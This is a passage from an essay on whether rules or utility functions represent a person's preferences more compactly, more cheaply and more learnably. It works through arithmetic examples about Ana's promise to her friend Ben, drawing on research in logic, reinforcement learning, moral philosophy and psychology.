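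|---|---|---|
| At least one of n friends comes | One condition using "or" | 2ⁿ − 1 conditions using only "and" |
| All n friends come | One condition using "and" | 2ⁿ − 1 conditions using only "or" |
| An even number of n guests | Two goals, with a condition of at most about n² terms | A number of conditions that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a multiple of √n, using "and" and "not" |
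| For each of n chores, Ben or a neighbour does it | One condition with 2n terms | At least 2ⁿ conditions using "and" and "not", if all weights are positive |

With ten friends, the restricted version of each of the first two needs 1,023 conditions. Neither "and" alone nor "or" alone is always more compact. If we also allow "not", lists that use only "and" and lists that use only "or" become equally compact, because we can replace "all of these" with "not any of the opposites" and adjust the constant. Lists that mix all three words in one condition are more compact still. The result about an even number of guests needed a long indirect proof because every possible list of simpler conditions had to be excluded. The paper leaves several comparisons open, including whether giving up "not" reduces compactness more than giving up the freedom to mix "and" with "or".

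These differences can be large only when conditions mention many aspects at once. With ten aspects, there are a limited number of possible conditions about three of them, so the choice of logical words can't change the length of the list much. The results also compare unordered lists of goals. In Ana's original rules, the first rule that applies decides the outcome, so those rules need a separate comparison.

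With weighted goals, comparing two outcomes is easy and finding the best one is hard, while the reverse is true of CP-nets. To compare two outcomes, we check which conditions each one meets and add up the weights. Finding the best outcome is NP-complete, even if no condition mentions more than two aspects. It is easy if every condition mentions a single aspect, because we can then settle each aspect separately. It is also easy if no condition contains "not" and no weight is negative, because the best outcome then has every answer yes.

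### Recent work on learning the weights

Each added weight is also one more thing to learn about Ana. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) studies how to learn the weights in a sum by asking a person which of two options she prefers. For d weights and a permitted error of ε, the minimum number of questions for any method grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). Halving the error adds a fixed number of questions to this minimum, while going from 10 weights to 55 multiplies it by 5.5. The bound assumes that every answer is correct, but the paper warns that real answers may be unreliable, especially when two options are almost equally good.

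Asking about fewer aspects at a time could make the task easier. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025), each question describes the options by only a few of their attributes, and the person picks an option or says that none of these attributes matters to her. The method uses her answers to find the key attributes and narrow down their weights. It assumes that an attribute has the same weight no matter which others the question leaves out. This assumption would often fail for someone like Ana. If she were asked whether she would rather live in Dev's city, with no mention of work or savings, she would have to guess at both before answering.

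None of the formats above records the order of events, unless we add an aspect for each possible order. Ana may care whether she told Ben before or after Saturday that she couldn't come. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) represents such preferences with automata, which move from state to state as events happen, and studies how to learn these automata from comparisons between sequences. Ideally, the learner would find the smallest automaton that fits the comparisons. But the preferences behind them may need a larger automaton, so the smallest one that fits can still be wrong about the next comparison.

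## Is a list of rules shorter than a utility function?

The counts of tables, weights and goals so far measured length in particular formats. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, depends much less on the format. By this measure, if a list of rules and a utility function represent the same preferences, neither can be much shorter than the other.

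### If any program is allowed

Suppose a program R contains Ana's rules. It takes a description of her situation and of an act, and outputs "permitted" or "forbidden". We can turn R into a utility function by adding a wrapper, a short piece of code that assigns 1 to an outcome if R permits the act that led to it and 0 if R forbids it. In a comment on Kaj Sotala's essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), timtyler proposed a similar wrapper that assigns 1 to whatever the person will actually do and 0 to everything else.

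Suppose a program U computes Ana's utility for any outcome. A different wrapper runs U on the outcome of every available act and permits the acts with the highest utility. Together, U and the wrapper form a program for the rule "choose an act with the highest utility".

Neither wrapper depends on what Ana cares about. If the 1-or-0 wrapper has length a and the choose-the-highest wrapper has length b, then

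shortest utility program ≤ shortest rule program + a

shortest rule program ≤ shortest utility program + b

The shortest utility program here means the shortest program for any utility function that ranks exactly the permitted acts highest. Its length differs from that of the shortest rule program by at most the larger of a and b, however many rules Ana has. If we allow any program, the length of the shortest one depends almost entirely on her preferences, whether we write them as rules or as a utility function.

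### How far the argument reaches

In an ordinary programming language, each wrapper might take a hundred characters. Ana's three original rules for Saturday take just under 200 characters in English, so a difference of that size matters for them, but it would be negligible for a record of everything she cares about.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. We can run a program from one language in another by adding an interpreter, which again adds only a fixed length, but an interpreter can be much longer than either wrapper. The argument limits the difference between the two lengths, but we usually can't calculate the lengths themselves, because no general method can find the shortest program for every job.

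Both programs must also work from the same description of each outcome. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out, the description has to include everything that matters to the person, such as whether taking a biscuit would be polite. But it shouldn't include what the program is supposed to work out. If every description ended with a line stating whether Ana had broken one of her rules, U would only need to read that line, and it would be tiny only because we had moved her rules into the descriptions.

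Another commenter objected to timtyler that utilities belong to outcomes, and that a decision rarely guarantees a single outcome. The wrapper still works if each outcome includes the act and the situation in which Ana chose it. Every possible outcome of a permitted act then has a utility of 1, so the act's expected utility is also 1. However, these utilities don't measure how much worse a bad outcome would be for her.

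The wrapper also gives all forbidden acts the same utility. If Ben holds Ana to her promise, a day with Dev and a paid shift both get 0, although she prefers the day with Dev. We can recover this preference if R also covers choices between only two options. A longer wrapper could run R on every pair of options on a menu and count how many comparisons each option wins. This wrapper still has a fixed length, and it recovers Ana's ranking of the options as long as her choices meet Brown's conditions.

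No wrapper can recover comparisons that the rules don't contain. The two instructions we derived from Ana's table rank three outcomes if Ben holds her to the promise and three others if he releases her. There are 20 ways to merge these rankings into a single ranking of all six outcomes. The table contains one of the 20, and specifying which one takes a little over four bits of information that the instructions don't contain. If the utilities must also apply to gambles, each further decimal digit of each number adds more than three bits. A utility function can therefore be longer than a set of rules simply because it contains more information about her.

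Finally, the argument ignores running time, and a very short program can take far too long to be of any use.

### Ten duties in order

Nobody writes down their values as the shortest possible program, so we also need to compare more ordinary formats. Suppose Ana has ten duties in strict order of priority, and she either keeps or breaks each one. To compare two outcomes, she finds the most important duty that she keeps in only one of them, and prefers that outcome.

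A sum can reproduce this ranking if keeping the duties adds 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, in order of importance. If she keeps only the most important duty, her total is 512, which is more than the 511 she would get by keeping only the other nine. Each weight is greater than all the later ones together, so keeping less important duties can never make up for breaking a more important one. These are the smallest whole numbers that work, because the last weight must be at least 1, the one before it more than 1, the one before that more than 2 + 1, and so on.

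For ten duties, the two formats are about equally long, since the sum adds only 19 digits to the list of names. For a hundred, the largest weight has 30 digits, but we could replace all the numbers with an instruction to double the weight at each step up the list. As with the rule against killing, the two formats can fail to match if Ana doesn't know what each act will lead to.

Psychologists have studied the same relationship in methods for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes one such method, called "take the best". To guess which of two American cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants, someone using it goes through six yes-or-no clues, starting with the most reliable, which is whether the city has rent control. The first clue on which the cities differ determines the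 guess.

We can replace take the best with a sum that gives the clues weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In the published data, Los Angeles then scores 63, New York 62, Chicago 23 and New Orleans 14. Take the best puts the cities in the same order, so both methods wrongly rank New York above Chicago, which actually had more homeless people per million.

Gigerenzer and colleagues credit the general theorem to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, who published it in 2002. According to the theorem, take-the-best performs exactly as well as a weighted sum if the weights follow the same order as the clues and each weight is greater than the total of all the later ones. Of the 20 sets of real data that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, 4 had such weights. In the other 16, several weaker clues could together outweigh a stronger one. The theorem is about guessing facts, but its arithmetic also applies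 to duties. Whether Ana's duties have such weights depends on whether she would ever let several minor duties outweigh a major one.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Ana's original rules for Saturday form a decision list, in which the first rule that applies decides. Suppose she has another decision list for whether to help Ben move, with the strongest considerations at the top:

| Condition | What Ana does | Weight in a sum |
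|---|---|---|
| Ben is leaving a violent flatmate | Goes | +3 |
| Dev is in hospital | Stays away | −2 |
| Ben has no other helper | Goes | +1 |
| Ana has a cold | Stays away | −1 |
| None of these | Goes | +1, which always counts |

The sum gives the same decisions as the list if Ana goes when the total is positive and stays away otherwise. For example, if she has a cold, Dev is in hospital, and Ben is leaving a violent flatmate but has other helpers, the total is 1 − 1 − 2 + 3 = 1, so she goes. These are the smallest whole numbers that work.

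If we keep adding stronger conditions, each reversing the verdict of the one below, the next weights are 5, 8 and 13, each the sum of the previous two. With 40 conditions, the largest weight is about 102 million. *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (Podolskii and Proskurin, 2022) discusses a result by Richard Beigel which implies that the weights for such lists must grow exponentially in any plain sum.

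A weight of 102 million takes only nine digits to write, so the sum is still fairly short. The bigger problem is that the weight has to be exact. Lowering it by 1 per cent takes off about 1 million, which is more than any of the 30 smallest weights, and the sum would then get some of Ana's decisions wrong. We need to know only the order of the conditions to write the decision list.

Interactions can make the weights smaller. Suppose the list has n conditions and the sum may include terms for combinations of up to d of them. Podolskii and Proskurin prove that weights totaling about 2 to the power of n/d² are then enough, up to a constant factor in the exponent, provided that d is small compared with n. Beigel's result shows that some lists need weights this large, apart from the constant. But a sum with interactions may also need many more terms, since even forty conditions form 780 pairs.

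The weighted goals from the previous section can avoid large numbers if we give each rule the goal "this condition holds and none of the stronger ones does", with a weight of 1 if Ana goes and −1 if she stays away. Exactly one goal then applies in each case. But for 40 conditions and a default, the goals mention conditions 860 times, while the decision list mentions each condition once. The list is shorter because its rules are checked in order, so no rule has to state that the stronger conditions don't hold.

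### Six commitments out of eleven

For other preferences, the sum is much shorter than a list of rules. Suppose Ana has 11 commitments in a week and thinks the week went well enough if she kept at least 6. A sum needs 11 weights of 1 and a threshold of 6 to represent this preference.

Without a way to count, she needs a separate rule for each group of six commitments, such as "if you kept these six, the week went well enough". There are 462 of these groups, and we can't merge any of the rules. If a rule required only five particular commitments, a week in which she kept just those five would pass, and a rule that required a particular six wouldn't cover a week in which she kept a different six. Letting the rules mention broken commitments doesn't reduce the number. A decision list whose conditions each mention one commitment can't express her standard, because the first commitment on the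 list could decide the result by itself, and under her standard no single commitment can.

A flow chart is shorter. Ana could go through the commitments one at a time, count how many she has kept and how many she has broken, and stop when either count reaches six. Before she stops, each count is between 0 and 5, so the chart needs 6 × 6 = 36 boxes. In English she needs only one short rule, "keep most of your commitments", because the word "most" replaces the counting steps.

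Some formal languages can also express counts. *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (2019) studies decision lists whose conditions can be weighted counts with a threshold. In this language, Ana's 462 rules become one rule and a default, and her exceptions about helping Ben stay short. But Gröger, Turán and Vatan proved lower bounds on how long such a list must be to decide whether the number of pairs in which both answers are "yes" is odd. People rarely have preferences like that, but they often care about both priorities and totals. A format that can express only one of them will make some ordinary preferences look complicated.

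### Which properties matter, and how they matter

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) combines features of rules and rankings by representing a moral theory in two parts. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in each situation, and the other specifies which sets of properties outweigh which. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every other available option.

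This format can be short even when no ranking of the options fits. For the rule that accepts anything worth at least 80 per cent of the best alternative, the only property that matters is whether an option meets that standard, and having that property outweighs lacking it.

They also show how to represent a circle of preferences, using an example inspired by Larry Temkin:

| What we could do | Total welfare |
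|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Suppose we should choose the option with more total welfare when comparing the first two rows, and again when comparing the last two, but should cure the young person if the only alternative is preventing slight impairments. No ranking of the three options fits these judgements. Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which an option has if someone would lose very much more from it than anyone would lose from some available alternative. Preventing slight impairments is disrespectful only when we could cure the young person instead. All three judgements then follow from a weighing without cycles, in which any option without this property outweighs any option with it, and total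 welfare decides all other cases.

The length of such a representation, like that of a utility function, depends on whether the properties interact. Dietrich and List call a theory "atomistic" if adding the same properties to two sets never changes which set outweighs the other, and "holistic" if doing so can change this. They quote an example of holism from Jonathan Dancy, in which a law against something is usually a reason not to do it, but may be a reason to do it as a protest.

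We also have to limit which properties count, just as we had to limit how finely to divide outcomes. Otherwise, we could fit any set of verdicts by giving each case its own property, such as "being this option in this situation". Dietrich and List therefore suggest using only properties that are natural, simple or salient to people.

When we compare lengths, we also need to count the definitions of the properties. "Polite" is a single word, but a program that recognised politeness at any dinner table would be long. Similarly, Ana can tell Dev that she keeps her promises unless something much more serious comes up, and he understands because he already knows what she considers serious. Someone who didn't know her would need a longer explanation, whether she gave it in rules or in numbers.

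### Can human values be compressed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Fake Utility Functions* that no simple utility function captures human morality. He was replying to people who thought it would be enough to program a superintelligent AI with a single principle, such as maximising complexity. He thinks people have many values that don't all derive from one underlying aim. For example, a mother doesn't need a more general theory to love her daughter. In his view, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so expecting to compress them into a simple function is like expecting to compress a large computer file to 10 bits.

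This argument doesn't favour rules over utility functions. If a short list of rules fitted all of Ana's choices, the 1-or-0 wrapper would turn it into a short utility function. So if her values are too complex for a short utility function, they are also too complex for a short list of rules. Yudkowsky rejects only simple utility functions and says a utility function can have any number of terms.

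The complexity of human values is harder to judge. People may not derive one value from another, but a short program might still generate them all. The digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program can print as many of them as we like. We can say only that nobody has found such a program for human values, although moral philosophers have long looked for simple principles.

The comparison with 10 bits also sets a very low standard. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and there are 720 ways to order the six outcomes in Ana's original table. So 10 bits are only just enough to record how she ranks the outcomes of one Saturday. Her values as a whole must take far more, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate whether they take thousands of bits or billions.

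One reader of his essay recommends trying to summarize your morality in as few explicit values as possible, then looking for cases where the summary fails. In those cases, the reader often finds that their morality needs to change rather than the summary. If Ana did this, her values might become simpler, but a short summary would still misrepresent the preferences she has now.

Sotala accepts that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but thinks it would usually be a poor model. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who objects that utility theory doesn't explain what motivates people, how their preferences change or how they deliberate. Sotala describes a possible improvement, decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend set out in 1993.

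In one of his examples, option A gains 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while option B loses 500 in the first case and gains 500 in the second. The person leans towards A while thinking about the first event and towards B while thinking about the second. These leanings add up until one option reaches a threshold, which is higher for important decisions. The same person may therefore choose differently on different occasions.

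Ana might likewise waver on Friday night between Ben and Dev, and her answer might depend on when Dev asked. To fit all her answers, a utility function would have to include the moment of asking as something she cares about. Many such additions would make it very complicated. A fixed list of rules has the same problem, since it doesn't describe wavering either. A shorter model might combine a simple utility function with a separate account of how her attention shifts. When a commenter pointed out that simple utility functions predict a good deal in economics, Sotala agreed that they can be useful simplified models in some situations.

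Another difficulty is that different combinations of what Ana wants and how she decides can explain the same behaviour. Suppose she sleeps through her alarm and lets Ben down. Timtyler's version of the wrapper assigns a utility of 1 to sleeping in and 0 to keeping her promise. We could also suppose that she wants to keep her promises but sometimes oversleeps. Or we could reverse the sign of every utility and suppose that she always chooses the option with the lowest, which would predict exactly the same behaviour as the wrapper with a program of almost the same length.

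Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't separate a person's true combination of goals and decision process from others that would lead us to serve that person very badly. They conclude that we also need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that we can't get these from observing behaviour alone. If Ana tells us that she overslept and is sorry, we can treat her absence as a mistake only if we assume that her apology shows what she wanted.

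## Which is cheaper to act on?

The shortest way to write down Ana's values need not be the easiest one to use on a Saturday morning. If she follows the rule "keep your promises", she has to remember whether she has promised anyone the day, check that the promise still stands, and work out which act would keep it. To maximise expected utility, she has to:

1. list the acts open to her;
2. list the possible outcomes of each act;
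3. estimate how probable each outcome is, given the act;
4. assign each outcome a utility;
5. work out the expected utility of each act, and choose the act with the highest.

Suppose she considers helping Ben, seeing Dev and working the shift, and is unsure about the answers to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ben's other helper will turn up. The answers can combine in 32 ways, so the three acts have 96 possible outcomes, and she needs a probability and a utility for each.

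An additive utility function needs less information. If it has one term for each question, Ana needs only the probability of a "yes" to each question under each act, or 15 probabilities in all. If the questions also interact in pairs, she needs the probability that both answers are "yes" for each of the ten pairs under each act, which adds 30 and brings the total to 45. Interactions therefore make a utility function harder to apply as well as longer to write down.

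Even listing the acts can take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the example of a salad bar. Taking every ingredient you like requires only one check per ingredient, but some of them may not go together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. If you consider combinations, 30 ingredients make more than a billion possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years. The things Ana could do in a day combine in the same way.

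Rules can be hard to apply too. Stenseke examined problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and found most of them intractable, meaning roughly that the work grows exponentially or faster with the size of the problem. For people who follow rules, the difficulties include applying very general rules, anticipating what others will do, and working out what several duties jointly imply. For example, if Ana has made twenty promises that compete for the same hours, finding the schedule that keeps the most of them can be very hard. These results are about finding the best possible answer in the worst cases, and a good enough answer is often much easier to find.

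Ana doesn't always have to finish the calculation, either. If breaking her promise to Ben lowers her utility by 70, and everything else at stake on an ordinary Saturday adds up to less than 50, she can go to Ben's without working out the exact total, just as she could if she followed her rule.

### What the present doesn't show

Ben might stand on his doorstep with the same boxes on two mornings, and Ana might owe him help on only one of them because of a promise she made the Tuesday before. A utility function over outcomes can account for this because an outcome includes its history. But computer scientists often use a Markov reward, a kind of function that takes less computation. It scores each moment by the current situation and act alone, then adds up the scores, usually giving later ones less weight.

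According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Markov rewards are popular more because they are easy to compute with than because of what they can express. Suppose Ana is planning ten days. Each day she could be in any of 20 situations, with three acts available in each, and she knows where each act leads. She can work backwards from the last day, finding the best act in every situation, in 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 steps. This method, called dynamic programming, works because the best way to continue from a situation doesn't depend on how she reached it. Without it, she might have to add up the daily rewards of all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, which takes 590,490 steps.

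*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the situation consists only of the current position. Four ways of behaving are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward ranks all four above all the others.

Another of their examples has the same structure as this one. Ana wants to see Ben on one evening and Dev on the other, Monday and Tuesday, and doesn't mind who comes first. If the situation includes only the day of the week, Tuesday's scores can't depend on whom she saw on Monday. Ranking "Ben, then Dev" above "Ben twice" requires seeing Dev on Tuesday to score more than seeing Ben, but ranking "Dev, then Ben" above "Dev twice" requires it to score less. This is the same problem as with Ana's job and her move, except that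 the sum now runs over days instead of aspects.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks for small environments, mostly with four situations and three acts, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both. Whoever writes the reward must therefore know where it will apply, whereas the rule "keep your promises" doesn't need to be rewritten when Ana moves to another city.

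*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples but no general conditions. That paper derives exact conditions for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that concern what is possible as well as what happens. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes a more general result. A Markov reward can represent preferences over ways of behaving if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, an earlier event must not change how much better one future is than another, apart from a constant discount for the delay. Ana's preferences violate this condition because promising Ben the day reverses her preference between helping him and seeing Dev.

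We can solve this problem by adding memory to the description of the situation, so that "Ana has promised Ben Saturday" becomes a fact about the present. A reward machine can provide this memory. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes it as an automaton that compresses the past into its current state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a program earns 1 for reaching a marketplace if it collected gold on the way, 1.1 if it collected platinum, and nothing if it did things in the wrong order. The marketplace is the same each time, but the reward differs because the machine's state differs. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for the goals its own machines encode, the best behaviour depends only on the current situation and the machine's state.

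The memory can be compact, but planning with it may still take a lot of computation. If Ana has made ten promises and each is either open or settled, she can record them all in ten yes-or-no diary entries. But those entries have 1,024 possible combinations, and dynamic programming treats each combination as a different situation. Her 600 steps could become 614,400, more than it took to add up every plan.

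Ana avoids this work by looking in her diary for promises that fall due today. She can do the same with a utility function that subtracts a penalty for each broken promise, as long as keeping one doesn't make it harder to keep another. So the 1,024 combinations come from using a general planning method, which many utility functions don't need. If her promises compete for her time, she has to look ahead even if she follows rules.

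### Ambulances, wheelchairs and drones

To enforce a ban on vehicles in a park, a warden only needs to recognise a vehicle. But Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, point out that the ban, read literally, keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs. It also lets in drones, which aren't exactly vehicles but may be just as dangerous and disruptive.

We could add these cases to the rule, banning vehicles and drones but exempting ambulances and wheelchairs. The warden's job stays easy, but whoever writes the rule has to foresee other exceptions, such as fire engines and mobility scooters. We could instead ban anything that makes the park less safe or peaceful, unless there is a greater need for it. This covers cases that nobody foresaw, but the warden then has to predict the effects of each arrival and weigh them against the need. That is much the same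 work as computing expected utility.

Awad and colleagues suggest that people apply a rule quickly and use slower reasoning about outcomes or possible agreements to decide when to override it. Whether this saves effort depends on how often the slower reasoning is necessary. Levine, Chater and colleagues argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* that a rule is useful when the effort it saves over many uses outweighs the harm from its errors. "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere but is usually wrong. A ban on stealing from one particular woman in one particular café on 7 May is always right but saves no effort, because the case is unlikely to come up twice.

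Suppose weighing everything up costs Ana 2 units of utility in time and attention, and always gives the right answer. Her rule about promises takes no effort, but it is wrong once in 50 times, and each mistake costs her 60 on average. A third method is to follow the rule unless somebody is in danger. Checking for danger costs 0.1. She finds some on one Saturday in 20, and then weighs everything up, which adds another 0.1 on average. If this prevents four-fifths of the expected loss from mistakes, the costs per Saturday are:

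| How Ana decides | Effort | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always weighs everything up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always follows the rule | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Follows the rule unless someone is in danger | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The mixed method does best here because danger is easy to notice and accounts for most of the serious mistakes. If the exceptions had nothing obvious in common, Ana would have no quick way to know when to stop and think.

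### Hare's two levels

Ana can't redo this comparison every Saturday, since that would take more effort than it saves, so she needs to choose her rules in advance. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare built a moral theory on the division between choosing rules and applying them. At the "intuitive" level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned to hold firmly. At the "critical" level, they choose those principles, and settle conflicts between them, by considering everyone's preferences impartially. Hare imagines an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias towards itself. It would not need the intuitive level. People do, because they lack information and time and are good at finding excuses for themselves.

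Hare was a utilitarian, but Ana could divide her thinking the same way with a utility function that gives extra weight to Ben and Dev. She would use the function to choose her rules, and would usually follow those rules when deciding how to act.

If she keeps promises only because doing so usually works out better, she seems to have no reason to keep one when she feels sure that breaking it would be better. Hare replies that feeling sure isn't good enough evidence. Suppose she feels sure on 20 occasions and breaks her promise each time. If she is right on 12 of them, gaining 10 each time, and wrong on the other eight, losing 20 each time, she loses 40 overall. But if she is right on 16 of the 20, she gains 80, so the argument supports firm rules only for someone whose judgement is poor enough in such cases.

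### Rules as stored agreements

Levine and colleagues agree that rules save effort, but think rules approximate the agreements people would reach by bargaining. They think moral judgement mainly helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that everyone involved would accept. Ideally, those people would bargain over each case. Since this is rarely practical, people imagine what the others would agree to, or reuse earlier agreements in the form of rules. Levine and colleagues call the theory resource-rational contractualism because these shortcuts give up some accuracy to save effort.

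The agreements people would reach don't always maximise total benefit. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first has no reason to agree. In a standard model, the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the division with the largest product of gains, which is five tokens each, worth $5 to the first person and $10 to the second.

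Promises fit this idea well. On the contractualist view, Ana should keep her promise to Ben unless he releases her or would do so if she could ask him. If promises were only a means of maximising total benefit, she should break it whenever someone else would gain slightly more than Ben would lose. The contractualist test for exceptions is fairly easy to apply. If Dev is in hospital and Ana can't reach Ben, she only has to imagine one conversation with Ben, and she can be confident of his answer.

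Experiments give the theory some support. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is out of reach. Participants tended to find this permissible if the neighbour's share of the money would be large enough that they would have agreed to the plan. A model of imagined bargaining fitted these judgements better than models based on rules or welfare. Other experiments found that many people judge acts by asking what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same. The theory also predicts that people use this question to choose rules, but Levine and colleagues say this prediction still needs testing.

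Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene instead explain moral rules as approximations to maximising welfare that take little effort to use. Levine and colleagues also accept that their theory doesn't cover harmless acts that people condemn, or the duty to care for one's own children, who have almost no bargaining power. It also implies that nothing is wrong with a terrible job if the worker accepts it for lack of any alternative, though many people disagree.

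Bargaining power is also a problem for the theory's account of friendship. Levine and colleagues suggest that we may feel stronger obligations to people who have more alternatives to us. Ben's claim on Ana would then be weaker if he had no other friends, but many people would think it stronger. Imagined bargaining also allows the excuses that worried Hare, since Ana may imagine that Ben is more forgiving than he is.

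The theory suggests when to use rules and when to use weights. Rules suit situations that keep recurring, such as collecting the children every Wednesday. Situations between friends or partners vary too much for this. For example, you might have to decide whether to cross town to pick up your partner's dry cleaning when you have an urgent deadline but their sister has just been arrested. Levine and colleagues think it is more efficient here to rely on a general sense of how much each person's interests count than to negotiate each time. So Ana might use a rule for her promises to Ben and a weight for the rest of their friendship.

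### Friends who calculate

Even if calculation took no effort, it might spoil a friendship. In 1976 Michael Stocker described a bored and lonely hospital patient who is delighted when Smith visits, until the patient learns that Smith came because he thought it was his duty, or because he couldn't think of anyone easier to cheer up. Bernard Williams described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if his motive is that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife.

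These examples count against consciously following rules as well as against calculating. Smith cites a duty, and the husband relies on a principle about what is permissible. Ben would presumably prefer Ana to come because he needs her and she is fond of him.

Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a person can judge her life by its outcomes without deliberating about them. A tennis player may win more matches by concentrating on the game than by thinking about winning. Similarly, Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" helps her friends out of affection, because people who do so generally bring about more good than people who calculate. But she would change how she lives if she came to believe it wasn't morally defensible.

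Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley objected in 1995 that this still isn't friendship. Railton's consequentialist acts from affection, but she would end a friendship if she thought that would do more good overall. Friends do part, perhaps because one betrays the other or they grow apart, but Cocking and Oakley think a commitment that depends on the overall good is the wrong kind.

Their objection is aimed at people who ultimately care about everyone's good impartially. Ana's utility function already gives extra weight to Ben, so a small gain to strangers would not make her drop him. A large enough gain would if that weight is finite, but this doesn't show that she isn't a real friend, because a real friend can still let someone down to save a hundred lives. If Railton is right, the function can also describe her preferences without her consulting it.

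### Whom people choose as friends

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four online studies, with 2,086 participants in total, on what people think of those who put the greater good first. Some participants read about a choice between helping a relative and helping a larger number of strangers, such as whether to give money to a grandson for car repairs or to a charity. Others read about whether to kill one person to save more. Participants then rated someone who had favoured one option or the other. The table gives the average ratings of that person as a potential friend, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

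| Participants | Against killing one to save more | For killing one to save more | Favours helping the relative | Favours helping the strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | not studied | not studied | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| 953 | 5.59 | 4.31 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
| 485 | 5.72 | 3.95 | 5.39 | 4.88 |
| 456 | 5.46 | 4.38 | 5.38 | 4.54 |

Ratings of each person as a potential spouse followed the same pattern. For less personal roles, favouring the relative was no clear advantage. In the first two studies, participants thought the person who favoured strangers would make a better political leader, but the last two found no difference.

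Two of the studies also involved real money. In one, participants could send a partner up to 30 cents, which the experimenters doubled, and the partner could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 20.1 cents to partners who opposed the killing and 17.2 cents to partners who supported it. In the other, participants chose whether to cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them. 73 per cent of those paired with an opponent of the killing cooperated, compared with 57 per cent of those paired with a supporter. Whether the partner favoured relatives or strangers made no clear difference in either game.

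This distrust may not be justified. Participants who favoured the greater good cooperated at least as often as the rest (77 per cent against 64 per cent), although the difference was not significant in the fuller analysis. Everett and colleagues point out that these were single games between strangers, which may reveal little about how people treat their friends.

The studies didn't measure whether people value predictability. The closest measure is a rating of reliability in the first study, which averaged 5.99 for the person who helped a relative and 5.24 for the person who helped strangers. But the two also gave different reasons, one citing duties and the other the happiness of more people. Participants may have preferred someone who follows rules, or just someone who cares more about those close to her. A utility function that gives relatives enough extra weight would lead to the same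 choice as the duty.

There is still reason to expect rules to make people easier to rely on. As Levine and colleagues note, it is usually easier to see whether someone has followed a rule than how she has weighed everyone's welfare. If Ben knows that Ana keeps her promises, he can plan his move around her. If he knows that she will weigh everything up again on Saturday morning, he has to guess what else might come up, and may pay a removal firm to be safe. Her calculation on Saturday comes too late to save him that money. To save it, she would have to decide earlier in the week to keep her word, and Ben would have to believe her.

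## Which is easier to learn?

Ben can plan around Ana's rule only if he knows what it is, and friends rarely tell each other their rules. Most of what he knows about her values comes from a limited number of things he has seen her do or heard her criticise. How easily he can infer a rule or a utility function from this evidence depends on his prior assumptions.

### Three broken promises

Suppose Ana's niece Mia hears adults call certain acts wrong and tries to work out the rule. She considers two. The narrow one, "don't break your promises", covers four kinds of case: telling a secret, reading a diary she promised not to open, eating a cake she promised to save, and giving away a toy she promised to keep. The broad one, "don't let promises be broken", covers those four and four more, in which Mia fails to stop somebody else from doing one of these things.

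Mia hears three examples that all fit the narrow rule. If each example is a random draw from the things the rule forbids, each one had a 1/4 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule and a 1/8 chance under the broad one. The chance of all three is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the broad one, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If she thought the two rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 89 per cent sure of the narrow one. A single example in which an adult blames someone for not stopping a friend would rule out the narrow rule.

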